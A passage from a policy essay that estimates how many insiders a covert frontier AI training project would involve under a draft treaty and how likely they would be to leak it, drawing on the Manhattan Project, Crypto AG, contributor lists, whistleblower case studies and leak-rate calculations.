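Groves also wanted to apply his rule inside Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer resisted because the scientists there had to combine results on explosives, metals and nuclear physics into a working bomb, and a problem in one field could ruin the design in another. Oppenheimer held regular meetings where scientific staff could discuss the whole project. Los Alamos needed this open discussion more than any other part of the project, but it was also where a spy could learn the most. Fuchs and Hall both belonged to the scientific staff.

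This is the position of the central person in the star network. The number of such people depends on how interdependent the parts of the work are. A cipher machine can have a secret weakness that only its designers and a chief executive understand, while a new kind of bomb seems to have required hundreds of informed scientists. Whether training an AI model in secret is more like the cipher machine or the bomb depends on what the staff do.

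#### Skilled people work it out

Compartmentalization also weakens over time, because people skilled enough to do difficult work can often guess what it is for. Suppose that in the project with eight insiders, each of the other 52 participants has a 10% chance per year of working out the purpose, and from then on has the same 1% chance per year of leaking it as the original insiders. Ignoring leaks of fragments, this raises the chance of exposure within two years from 15% to 23%.

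The effect is much larger over ten years. By then, about 34 of the 52 would have worked out the secret, and its chance of lasting that long would be about 6%, compared with 45% if none of them had. Dividing knowledge therefore protects a short project much better than a long one, unless the organizers keep replacing skilled participants before they guess. Participants who have already guessed the secret still know it after they leave.

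Crypto AG's secret lasted much longer than that calculation would suggest. It is easier for employees to work out that their employer has a secret than to be sure enough to accuse it in public. Crypto AG's engineers became suspicious, but their explanation was incomplete and they mostly kept it to themselves.

Skilled outsiders can draw inferences too, sometimes from the secrecy itself. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, which had recently filled the journals. He concluded, without information from any insider, that they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin that April. The Americans had kept their results out of the journals but had not published harmless papers in their place.

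#### Mistakes that nobody corrects

People who don't know what their work is for can't tell when it is going wrong. The physicist Richard Feynman described a dangerous example at Oak Ridge, where staff were storing enriched uranium dissolved in water. Some of them knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought they were safely below that amount. They didn't know that water slows neutrons, which lets a much smaller amount start a chain reaction. After a visiting scientist from Los Alamos noticed the danger, Feynman went to explain it, and Oppenheimer insisted that the plant's staff had to know enough physics to be safe.

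At Crypto AG, two engineers damaged the operation by doing their jobs well, because they didn't know its purpose. Frutiger repaired a customer's machines, and Caflisch designed a strong cipher. The managers had to intervene in ways that gave the staff further reason for suspicion.

The Swiss intelligence service had known about the Crypto AG arrangement since 1993, but the Swiss government learned of it only in late 2019. GPDel (2020), the report by the Swiss parliament's audit delegation for the intelligence services, found that even the head of the service had not heard about it from his predecessor. Because ministers didn't know about the arrangement, they couldn't decide whether to end it, and Switzerland allowed the company to export weak machines for another quarter of a century.

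Not knowing what their work is for can also slow people down. Feynman ran a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos who did calculations on punched-card machines. At first nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and the group had taken nine months to solve three problems. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the project to them. They then started working nights and inventing better methods, and solved nine problems in three months. Feynman credited the explanation, though the new methods and his own management must have helped.

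Compartmentalization protects a secret less if it slows the work, because everyone has to keep quiet for longer. In the example with 60 participants, telling only eight people lowered the chance of exposure over two years from 70% to 23%. If the project then takes four years instead of two, the chance rises to 41%. The advantage disappears if the project takes about four and a half times as long. If the whole project slowed down ninefold, as the calculations in Feynman's group did, it would take 18 years and have a 91% chance of exposure, so telling everyone would be safer.

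## How many people covert frontier training would involve

How much organizers gain by dividing knowledge depends on how many people the work needs. No treaty forbids frontier training yet, so there is no covert project whose staff anyone could count. But lawful developers often publish the names of the people who worked on a model, and those lists are a reasonable starting point for an estimate.

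Baker and colleagues state that large-scale AI development typically involves hundreds of people, based on the number of people credited for three well-known models from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people for GPT-4, Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini.

Several teams have since managed with far fewer people. In South Korea, *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists 60 contributors, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 52. The shortest list is for Trinity Large, an American model. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) names 23 people from two companies on its title page, along with the team of a third company that worked on the data. Arcee, which led the project, had 30 people, according to VentureBeat. The training run took 33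 days and cost about $20 million.

Frontier training still involves hundreds of people at the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists about 270 people in research and engineering and 48 in business and compliance.

| Model | Core contributors | Everyone listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |
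| DeepSeek-V4 | About 270 in research and engineering | About 318 |
| A.X K1 | 25 | 60 |
| Solar Open 2 | 39 | 52 |
| Trinity Large | No separate count | 23, plus a data company's team |

Trinity Large was not a frontier model, but training it would have violated the draft treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Trinity Large uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so its training took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. A serious violation could therefore involve a few dozen technical staff rather than several hundred.

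Small teams save a lot of work by copying. Sirovatka and colleagues took much of their model's design from published research, including DeepSeek's. A team that wanted to overtake the leading companies would have to work out for itself what those companies keep secret, so it would probably need more people.

### What the lists count

Baker and colleagues warn that developers don't define a contributor consistently. The GPT-4 figures exclude staff at Microsoft, which helped design and manage the training infrastructure. DeepSeek's lists differ even from one model to the next. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) credits data annotators, but the list for its successor has no separate section for them. Park and colleagues credit 13 people outside their core team, 11 of whom work at universities. All these lists probably leave out the people who built the data centres or supplied the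 chips.

Contributor lists can also overstate how many people training requires. They may include people who spent only a week on a model, and a company selling a product needs staff that a secret project would not. The 1,254 names listed for Gemini probably reflect Google's size and generosity with credit as much as the work that training requires.

A single contributor list also doesn't capture turnover. Ten of the 60 contributors to A.X K1 had changed affiliation by the time the report came out, and DeepSeek's V4 list marks ten people as having left. *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, Hoover Institution, 2026) counts 356 authors across DeepSeek's seven main papers, only 31 of whom appear on all seven. If those papers had described one long secret project, more people would have known about it than any single paper lists as authors, and many would have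 known only part of it.

### Who would know enough to reveal it

Researchers and engineers are often a minority of the people who take part in a violation. Baker and colleagues list who would know about three ways of cheating. If a company lies about a declared training run, the people who know are the researchers involved, the officials and managers who ordered the lie, and anyone who tampers with the monitoring equipment. If it secretly uses a data centre that inspectors already know about, the staff who manage the machines may know too. Using a hidden data centre adds the most people to those who know.

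Which of these participants are insiders depends on what the rules forbid. The table gives a rough judgment for each role under two possible rules.

| Role | Insider if only certain training runs are illegal? | Insider if unmonitored chips are illegal? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and managers who order the project | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers and engineers who train the model | Nearly always | Nearly always |
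| Data annotators | Rarely | Rarely |
| Data-centre operators | Sometimes | Yes |
| Builders, guards and suppliers | Rarely | If they know what the racks hold |
| Finance, procurement and legal staff | Sometimes | Often |

Suppose a hidden project has 285 participants: 50 researchers and engineers, 5 officials, 20 data-centre operators, 10 finance and procurement staff, and 200 builders, guards and suppliers. If only the training run is illegal, the insiders are the researchers and engineers, the officials and perhaps five of the operators, or 60 people. If the chips themselves are illegal, the insiders also include the other 15 operators, perhaps half of the finance and procurement staff, and a quarter of the builders, guards and suppliers, for a total of 130. In this invented example, a rule about chips could more than double the number of insiders while the number of participants stays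 the same.

Technical monitoring can also add insiders, because a covert project would need people to defeat it. Few people have the skills to tamper with chips or monitoring devices. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students, and that the handful of groups that are very good at breaking hardware all know each other. Another put the number in Europe at 200 or more. Someone with chip manufacturing experience told them that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about any change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several layers of approval.

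### A small pool of researchers

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have skills that matter for frontier AI, and a covert project would have to recruit its researchers from among them. The narrowest definition of this group includes only the technical staff of the leading companies. The widest includes every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company, which would be tens of millions of people, but few of them could advance the frontier.

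If such research became a crime, most of these people would probably stop. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. With a pool of 30,000, that would leave the equivalent of 300 to 3,000 researchers. Even 300 is about as many as DeepSeek lists for V4, but the remaining researchers would be scattered across many countries and couldn't easily find each other. The estimate is also a poor guide to a project run by a government, which could promise not to prosecute its researchers.

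#### Research on eight chips

Inventing better training methods can take far fewer people than training a large model. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated from the original papers how much computing each had taken to develop. About half could have been developed with no more than eight H100 chips.

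The best-known example is the Transformer, the design modern language models are based on. Its eight authors trained all their models on a single machine, which by Barnett's figures had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

The draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, so a small group could do a lot of this work without breaking the rule on chips. That is one reason the treaty's drafters also want to restrict research. Such a group would not need a hidden data centre, and its only insiders might be the researchers and a few people close to them.

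However, the finding probably understates the computing resources that successful research needs. Barnett counted only experiments in the published papers, so he left out most of the failures. He also left out later tests of whether a method still helped in much larger models. Scher notes that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that work in small experiments do badly at scale. Some innovations also needed many chips from the start. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across many chips, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, although the total computation was negligible.

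The amount of hardware used to develop new methods has also roughly doubled each year. If that continues, developing a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. But Barnett expects that researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully and look for ideas they can test with little compute.

The number of technical insiders therefore depends on the violation. Forbidden research on algorithms might involve ten people or fewer, and a training run just above the treaty's limit might involve a few dozen. Judging by DeepSeek, matching the best models would probably take a hundred people or more, unless AI can do much of their work.

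### Whether AI agents are shrinking the number

AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and their staff are quickly handing more work to AI agents. Epoch AI's Edelman and Emberson (2026) found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

More use of agents has not obviously led to smaller teams. The number of authors on DeepSeek's main papers rose from 223 to 356 in the year to spring 2026, even though Johnston and Zegart had tightened their rule for whom to include. A company racing its competitors has good reason to use agents to do more research rather than to cut staff. A covert project would have more reason to keep its staff small, so it may need fewer people than lawful teams have.

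How well agents do real work is a better guide. In Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

This suggests that a covert project would still need experts to check and correct what agents produce. Epoch AI mostly studies AI rather than training it, so the test may understate or overstate how much of a training project agents could handle. Any shortfall in agents' abilities may also be temporary, since Scher expects the balance to shift towards AI within several years.

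Even if agents could do all the research, Baker and colleagues expect that people would still lead the organization and build and maintain the data centres, and might also oversee how the AI is used. Suppose agents replace 45 of the 50 researchers and engineers in the hypothetical project with 285 participants. The number of participants falls by 16%, to 240. If only the training run is illegal, the number of insiders falls by three-quarters, from 60 to 15, because most of them were researchers or engineers. If unmonitored chips are illegal, it falls by about a third, from 130 to 85.

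A rule that makes the chips illegal would stay more effective as AI takes over research, because it turns builders and operators into insiders. It would do little to catch small groups that stay below the chip limit. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers, especially if they can run on an ordinary computer.

AI agents might also expose a covert project. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require companies to train AI agents that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. The organizers of a covert project could remove or omit this training, but the people who did so would also be insiders. It is unclear how reliably such agents would refuse and report, or how often they would report something innocent.

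### How much people at AI companies talk

People at AI companies often talk to reporters. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps insiders who want to raise concerns, selected 30 anonymous disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026. The 16 about AI safety appear in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*. Seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. AIWI found more anonymous cases in that year than cases with a named whistleblower in almost a decade.

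Some of these stories needed only one insider. An anonymous Meta employee was the source for a story about a 200-page internal document that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was real and revised it. Other stories had many sources. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's safety testing said the company had cut it from months to days, and more than 30 current and former xAI workers described users' requests for sexual images of children.

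One story would be unlikely to have so many sources if each insider decided independently whether to talk. Suppose 100 people knew about the shorter safety tests, and each had a 1% chance of talking to a reporter in a given year. The chance that eight or more would talk in the same year is about one in 100,000. More likely, one source led reporters to others, or people felt safer once they knew that colleagues were talking. The list is therefore better evidence that some secrets at AI companies come out than that any particular employee is likely to talk.

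The leaks behind the stories from early 2026 were varied. OpenAI insiders revealed that the company had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, a group of seven that promoted its stated mission, and that Stargate, the venture behind its $500 billion infrastructure plan, had not hired any staff. Another story covered Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted the company to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The story's six sources included senior officials, so people outside a company's staff can also reveal its secrets.

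Few of the leaks resemble exposing a secret training run. The closest may be the reports that Meta's large Llama 4 Behemoth model was not ready and that Meta had submitted a specially optimized version of a model for benchmark tests. Most of the others concerned how a company treated its users, its safety staff or its critics. An employee who objects to a policy can hope that publicity will change it, and may be less interested in revealing technical plans.

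According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, several DeepSeek insiders told a Chinese technology publication that the company had begun looking for outside investment in April 2026 because it needed money to train larger models and keep its staff. The leak was ordinary business gossip, but it suggests that reporters can find sources inside a Chinese AI company too.

AIWI may give the leaks too much credit when it says they had serious consequences, including US Senate investigations and a French police raid on xAI's offices. The raid came only days after the *Washington Post* published its story about xAI, so the police had probably been preparing it already.

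Leaking also became riskier. One of the 16 stories revealed that OpenAI's security team had used a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and documents to identify employees who had access to leaked information. Reporters learned this from an anonymous source, so the measure had not stopped all leaks.

#### What the list leaves out

None of this gives a value for p. AIWI lists only secrets that came out, so selection bias is a problem here too, and outsiders don't know how many people knew each secret.

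Even a company known for leaks could keep a secret for a few months. Suppose 50 people at such a company know about an embarrassing incident. In three months they accumulate 12.5 insider-years. If each of them has a 1% chance per year of exposing it, the secret has an 88% chance of lasting the three months. At 10% per year, it has a 27% chance. Three months can be long enough to matter, since Trinity Large's training run took about a third of that time.

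### Why a criminal project could be different

The employees in AIWI's cases mostly risked losing their jobs, being sued or damaging their careers. An OpenAI employee who tells a reporter about shorter safety tests is usually not admitting to any wrongdoing of their own. Insiders in a covert state project might risk prison, and many would be guilty of the violation themselves, as many were at Volkswagen.

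If making frontier research illegal drove away at least nine-tenths of the effort, as Scher guesses, the researchers who remained would tend to be those who cared least about the ban or believed most strongly in the project. They would probably talk less than those who left. This may not hold if a government forced researchers to take part, since some would resent it.

Leaking is also easier at a lawful company than it might be in a secret project, because employees can contact reporters, find lawyers and move to a competitor. ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek lost core contributors to Tencent, ByteDance and other companies. Soviet weapons scientists had few such opportunities, which helps explain why their leak rate was probably below about 0.02% a year.

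Other factors could make leaks more likely. Someone who thinks a secret AI project could kill everyone has a stronger motive to speak than someone who dislikes a chatbot policy. Many employees of lawful companies keep quiet because they think their employer is entitled to its secrets, and fewer would think so if their employer were breaking a treaty. A foreign government might also offer leakers a reward or asylum, which reporters can't do.

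A company in a democracy that secretly broke the rules would have much in common with OpenAI or Volkswagen, so the range of 0.1% to 1% per insider per year seems reasonable. For a closely guarded state project, the Soviet rate is probably a better guide. At that rate, the same number of insiders could be fifty times less likely to expose the project in a given year than at the top of the company range.

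## What the head count implies for detecting covert training

Covert frontier training might involve from about ten to a few hundred insiders. The table below shows how likely they would be to expose it at three annual leak rates: 0.1% and 1%, the ends of the range for ordinary companies, and 0.02%, the rough ceiling for the Soviet biological weapons scientists.

These rates count only leaks that led to exposure. If one leak in five leads to exposure, insiders leak five times as often as these rates show. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the chance of exposure, and the figure in brackets is the chance that at least one insider leaks.

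| Insiders | Years | 0.02% a year (guarded state project) | 0.1% a year (discreet company) | 1% a year (leaky company) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.2% (1%) | 1% (5%) | 10% (40%) |
| 10 | 3 | 0.6% (3%) | 3% (14%) | 26% (79%) |
| 50 | 1 | 1% (5%) | 5% (22%) | 39% (92%) |
| 50 | 3 | 3% (14%) | 14% (53%) | 78% (over 99%) |
| 300 | 1 | 6% (26%) | 26% (78%) | 95% (over 99%) |
| 300 | 3 | 16% (59%) | 59% (99%) | Over 99% (over 99%) |

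The leak rate affects the result more than anything else. It varies by a factor of 50 across the table, while the number of insiders varies by a factor of 30 and the time by a factor of three. It is also the input we know least about. Over one year, 300 insiders who leak as rarely as Soviet weapons scientists are less likely to expose a project than ten who leak as often as the staff of a leaky company.

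The table assumes that insiders decide independently. If 50 insiders all follow the lead of ten senior colleagues, the rows for ten insiders give a better estimate.

### Months of training, years of secrecy

A fraud or a cartel has to stay secret for as long as it makes money, usually years, but a training run can be over in weeks. If each of 50 insiders had a 1% chance per year of leaking, the chance of exposure would be 99% for a secret that had to last as long as Volkswagen's, and about 4% for one that had to last 33 days, the length of Trinity Large's training run.

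Most covert projects would need to stay secret for longer than 33 days, because somebody has to get the chips and set up the site before training starts. Suppose 20 insiders spend a year on that, and 50 then spend three months training the model. If each insider has a 1% chance per year of exposing the project, the chance of exposure is 12% during the three months of training but 28% over the whole fifteen months.

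A leak near the end may come too late to stop the project. Britain and the United States took almost seven months to protest to Moscow after Pasechnik defected. If a rival government needs six months to check a leak and respond, only a leak in the first nine months would come in time, and the chance of one is 14%. A later leak can still lead to sanctions, so it matters for deterrence even if the model already exists.

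Limits on chips help by making a violation take longer. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40% of that. At that rate, the 16 chips that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored would need about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. A run of 10^26 operations would take a month on 100,000 H100s and almost ten months on 10,000. A smaller site is harder to spot from a satellite, but the people who work there have to keep the secret for longer.

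A covert project may also need more than one training run. The AI Futures Project calculates that, under its own proposed deal, a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If so, 50 insiders would have a 39% chance of exposing it in the first ten years at an annual leak rate of 0.1% per person, and a 10% chance at 0.02%.

### How much to rely on people

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes could start soonest, but their effect depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. The usefulness of interviews depends on how well accomplices can lie. States may be able to gather intelligence without anyone's permission, but the results will be harder for third parties to check.

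The paper describes the six layers as largely independent and argues that a full version of any one of them could verify compliance on its own. That seems too optimistic for the three layers that depend on people, because the same loyal staff could defeat all three. Suppose half of all covert projects have completely loyal staff and escape all three methods, while in the other half each method independently has a 60% chance of success. Each method then catches 30% of all projects. Three fully independent methods that each caught 30% would together catch 66%, but these three would catch only 47%.

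Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about insiders. They argue that people working on a secret project may be afraid of superintelligence, and their draft treaty includes protection for whistleblowers. This fear is common among AI researchers. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at everything.

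But many people who have this fear build AI anyway. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10–25%. They note that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because it would happen without him. That excuse would be much weaker under a treaty, since someone working on a secret project could no longer assume that everyone else was racing. A frightened employee might therefore be more likely to talk after a ban than before it, unless the organizers hired only people who weren't frightened.

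#### Plan A's hidden project

To detect covert training, the AI Futures Project would rely more on monitoring chips than on whistleblowers. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, its July 2026 scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of the relevant computing capacity is in large data centres that countries could declare. The group also lists whistleblower protection as a useful policy, but its argument doesn't depend on it.

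The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort, beginning a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In the branch of the scenario where China tries this, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them do AI research, so the open projects have about 200 times the hidden project's research capacity.

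To win, the hidden project would have to both stay undetected and progress fast enough. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of this at less than 10%. The chance of detection could still be lower than 90%, because a project could stay hidden for years and fail by falling behind. The group thinks inspectors would very likely find a project of that size, but is less sure of this than of the 10% estimate.

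One reader of the group's blog objected that China would gain from the deal even if its hidden project failed, because the deal would slow down the Americans. That gives China a reason to sign the deal but not to cheat on it, since China would get the same benefit by complying and could lose that benefit if others discovered a hidden project.

A more serious problem is that the estimate doesn't apply to a treaty that stops development altogether. In Plan A, the hidden project has to keep up with rivals who are still improving their models. Under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, everyone else has stopped, so a much smaller project could take the lead. The 500,000 H100-equivalents in the scenario could reach that treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about an hour and a half.

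Plan A also requires companies to publish nearly everything about how they train AI. This makes declared projects easier to check, but a hidden project could copy the published methods and so need fewer researchers. The plan tries to limit this by letting AI improve mainly through more computing power, which is harder to copy.

### Thirty whistleblowers

If the leak rate matters most, verifiers should want to know what makes people talk. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each, reading interviews and news reports and filling in 58 fields of data. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Where they couldn't establish a fact in every case, they give a range.

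| Feature | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organization they exposed | At least 90% |
| Complicit in the wrongdoing | 20–33% |
| Had moral motives, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Bore a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |

At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is quick for exposing a fraud, but it could be too slow to catch a training run. Half of them reported inside the organization first, although at least 83% had gone outside by their final report. In a covert project, the organizers would mainly learn from an internal complaint that someone is unhappy.

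The study can't show how often insiders talk. Every whistleblower in it succeeded in reporting something, so it leaves out the people who kept quiet and most of those whom nobody believed. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by looking at colleagues who had stayed silent, but found too little information to publish. The finding about moral motives has the same weakness, because 87% of those who kept quiet may also have thought of themselves as moral.

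The cases are also famous, which probably explains why so few of the whistleblowers were anonymous. Thirty is a small sample. If a third of a random sample that size held a grudge, the share among all whistleblowers could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

Still, the obstacles these people faced suggest what verifiers could work on. At least 43% of the cases involved fear of retaliation, at least 47% involved social pressure, and at least 40% involved doubt that anyone would act on the report. These people spoke up anyway, so the obstacles may well have been worse for those who didn't.

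### Getting more people to talk

Beri and Baker recommend rewards, even though money was a motive in only about a quarter of their cases. Just four of the 30 whistleblowers had used a legal procedure that could have paid them. The model is the SEC's reward program, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports. According to Scher, it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

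They think AI whistleblowers should get an even larger share if the penalties aren't high enough, because some would be giving up extraordinary careers. Sam Altman of OpenAI has claimed that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. But the reward has to be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise an offender and a whistleblower could break the law together, collect the reward and split the profit.

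Rewards can't come from a share of the penalty if the offender is a government that refuses to pay, so the other members of the treaty would have to fund them. They might get more for their money from technicians than from star researchers, since $5 million would change an electrician's life but might not tempt someone with a $100 million offer. This is another advantage of making unmonitored chips illegal, because it turns more of the lower-paid staff into insiders.

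#### Anonymity and asylum

Anonymous reporting, through a lawyer or an online platform, makes retaliation harder, but it protects people less in a small project. If only ten people know a secret and it gets out, their employer has ten suspects. Of the four whistleblowers in the study who sought anonymity, two later lost it.

People in a small state project may therefore need a way out of the country more than anonymity. Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Beri and Baker suggest witness protection for those threatened with violence, and American S visas, which are available to foreigners who help the authorities with an investigation. A promise of asylum could matter a great deal to a researcher who attends conferences abroad, but it would do little for someone who can't travel, as most Soviet weapons scientists couldn't.

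#### Interviews

Interviews spare insiders from having to come forward, which is the hardest step. If inspectors interview everyone at a site in private, a person who talks doesn't stand out. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by giving inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Scher suggests that the interviewed researcher's own country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by the inspectors. For a state project, this could defeat the purpose, since few people would confess in front of an official from the government that ordered the violation.

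Lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Suppose inspectors interview 1,000 researchers, ten of whom work on a covert project, with a machine that catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of honest people. It will flag eight of the ten and 99 of the others, so more than 90% of the people flagged will be innocent. The results can't prove that anyone lied, but they narrow the investigators' list from 1,000 people to 107. The AI Futures Project expects much better lie detectors by 2040, which is one reason it thinks the two countries could be confident by then that no covert project exists.

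Scher also proposes two ways to make it harder for insiders to stay silent. First, world leaders could declare publicly that taking part in a covert project is a serious offence even if a superior ordered it. CIA director James Schlesinger sent a similar signal in 1973 when he ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Second, organizations with the skills to break the rules could be required to submit regular statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that they are doing no forbidden research. Volkswagen's engineers might have found it harder to accept their managers' decision if they had been required to sign a yearly statement that there was no defeat device.

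#### Someone competent to tell

None of this works if the office receiving the tips is overwhelmed. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 whistleblowers. Beri and Baker cite critics who say that only 30 to 50 employees sift the tips, or about 500 to 800 tips each per year. Beri and Baker want an AI whistleblower office to have more staff, and also to advise people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation. A technician, for example, may well not know how many operations a training run used or what the legal limit is.

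A competent recipient of leaks should raise both the leak rate and the share of leaks that lead to exposure, because people are more willing to talk if they expect someone to act. Suppose each of 50 insiders has a 0.5% chance per year of telling an outsider, and one leak in five leads to exposure. The chance of exposure within a year is then 5%. If a better recipient doubles both the leak rate and the share that lead to exposure, the chance rises to 18%.

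### What the law already protects

Employees of AI companies have some legal protection if they report wrongdoing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. It would protect a safety researcher but not an electrician who noticed an undeclared row of chips. The electrician would have to rely on California's older, more general law, which protects employees who report legal violations to the government. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

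Neither SB 53 nor the European directive offers whistleblowers a reward. The SEC does, but only for reporting violations of securities law, so its rewards would apply only if a company had also misled its investors. The lack of a treaty limiting training is a larger gap, because someone who reveals a large secret training run today may be revealing a trade secret rather than a violation. Laws against retaliation in California or Europe also would not protect an employee of a foreign government's project.

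### Four objections

One objection to relying on insiders to expose covert training is that organizers can vet their staff. The FBI ran rigorous background checks on everyone who worked on the Manhattan Project, according to AI Frontiers. Those checks looked for criminal records, and at least three Soviet spies got through. The objection mostly holds even though vetting is far from perfect. If loyalty and fear keep the leak rate down to 0.02%, even 300 insiders have only a 16% chance of exposing a project within three years.

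State backing makes covert training harder to detect. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one commenter argued that the American and Chinese governments could probably build covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than anyone else. A government can also stop its own police and courts from helping a whistleblower, who could then report only to foreign recipients.

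AI may make those foreigners harder to reach. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, suggests that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where intelligence officers will meet their sources. But it concludes that human sources will become more important, because AI will flood other channels with disinformation and may make electronic communication less secure.

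The third objection is that AI will leave fewer people who could talk. Suppose the invented project has 285 participants, including 50 researchers and engineers, and AI agents replace 45 of those 50. At a leak rate of 1%, the chance of exposure within a year falls from 45% to 14% if only the training run is illegal, and from 73% to 57% if the chips are illegal.

The people who remain may also have more reason to talk. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay about companies automating AI research in secret, points out that the risk of a leak grows with both the magnitude of the development and the number of people who know. A project in which AI does nearly all the research might alarm its last few employees more than an ordinary training run would.

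Rewards may attract false reports. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. Honest companies have less reason to comply if they expect to be punished anyway, but an office that weeds out false reports avoids this problem. A government could also plant a false tip to get inspectors into a rival country's data centre. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. Rules that are easy to check also help. Inspectors can count the chips in a building much more easily than they can establish what somebody computed on them last year.

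### When nobody talks

If the insiders keep quiet, verifiers have to rely on outside detection. Chip tracking limits how large a hidden project can be, even if nobody knows where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They think hiding a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but not impossible.

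Chip smuggling shows how much can get past existing controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's computing capacity. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000. If the median is right, more than half of the smuggling has left no public trace, although it must have involved many buyers, sellers and shippers. A treaty that put inspectors in chip factories would be much stronger than these controls, but the chips already missing when it began would remain unaccounted for.

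Verifiers can also monitor researchers instead of waiting for them to talk. Few researchers have the right skills, so intelligence agencies could notice if several of them changed jobs and stopped publishing at the same time. Flyorov correctly inferred from a similar halt in publications that an atomic bomb was being developed. Scher also suggests financial intelligence, which might detect hiring or chip rentals, and sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a covert project. Stings would catch some willing researchers and make the rest suspicious of genuine offers.

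Inspectors could be present at declared sites all the time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An inspector in the building can check the equipment, and employees can talk to them without having to find a foreign embassy or a reporter.

Outside detection adds most to the chance of exposure when the staff are loyal. Suppose satellites, power monitoring and chip records together have a 30% chance per year of finding a hidden site. For a project with 50 insiders and a leak rate of 0.02%, this raises the chance of exposure within a year from 1% to 31%. At a leak rate of 1%, it raises the chance from 39% to 58%. The true effect could be larger, because Volkswagen's case suggests that insiders become more willing to talk once outsiders have measurements.

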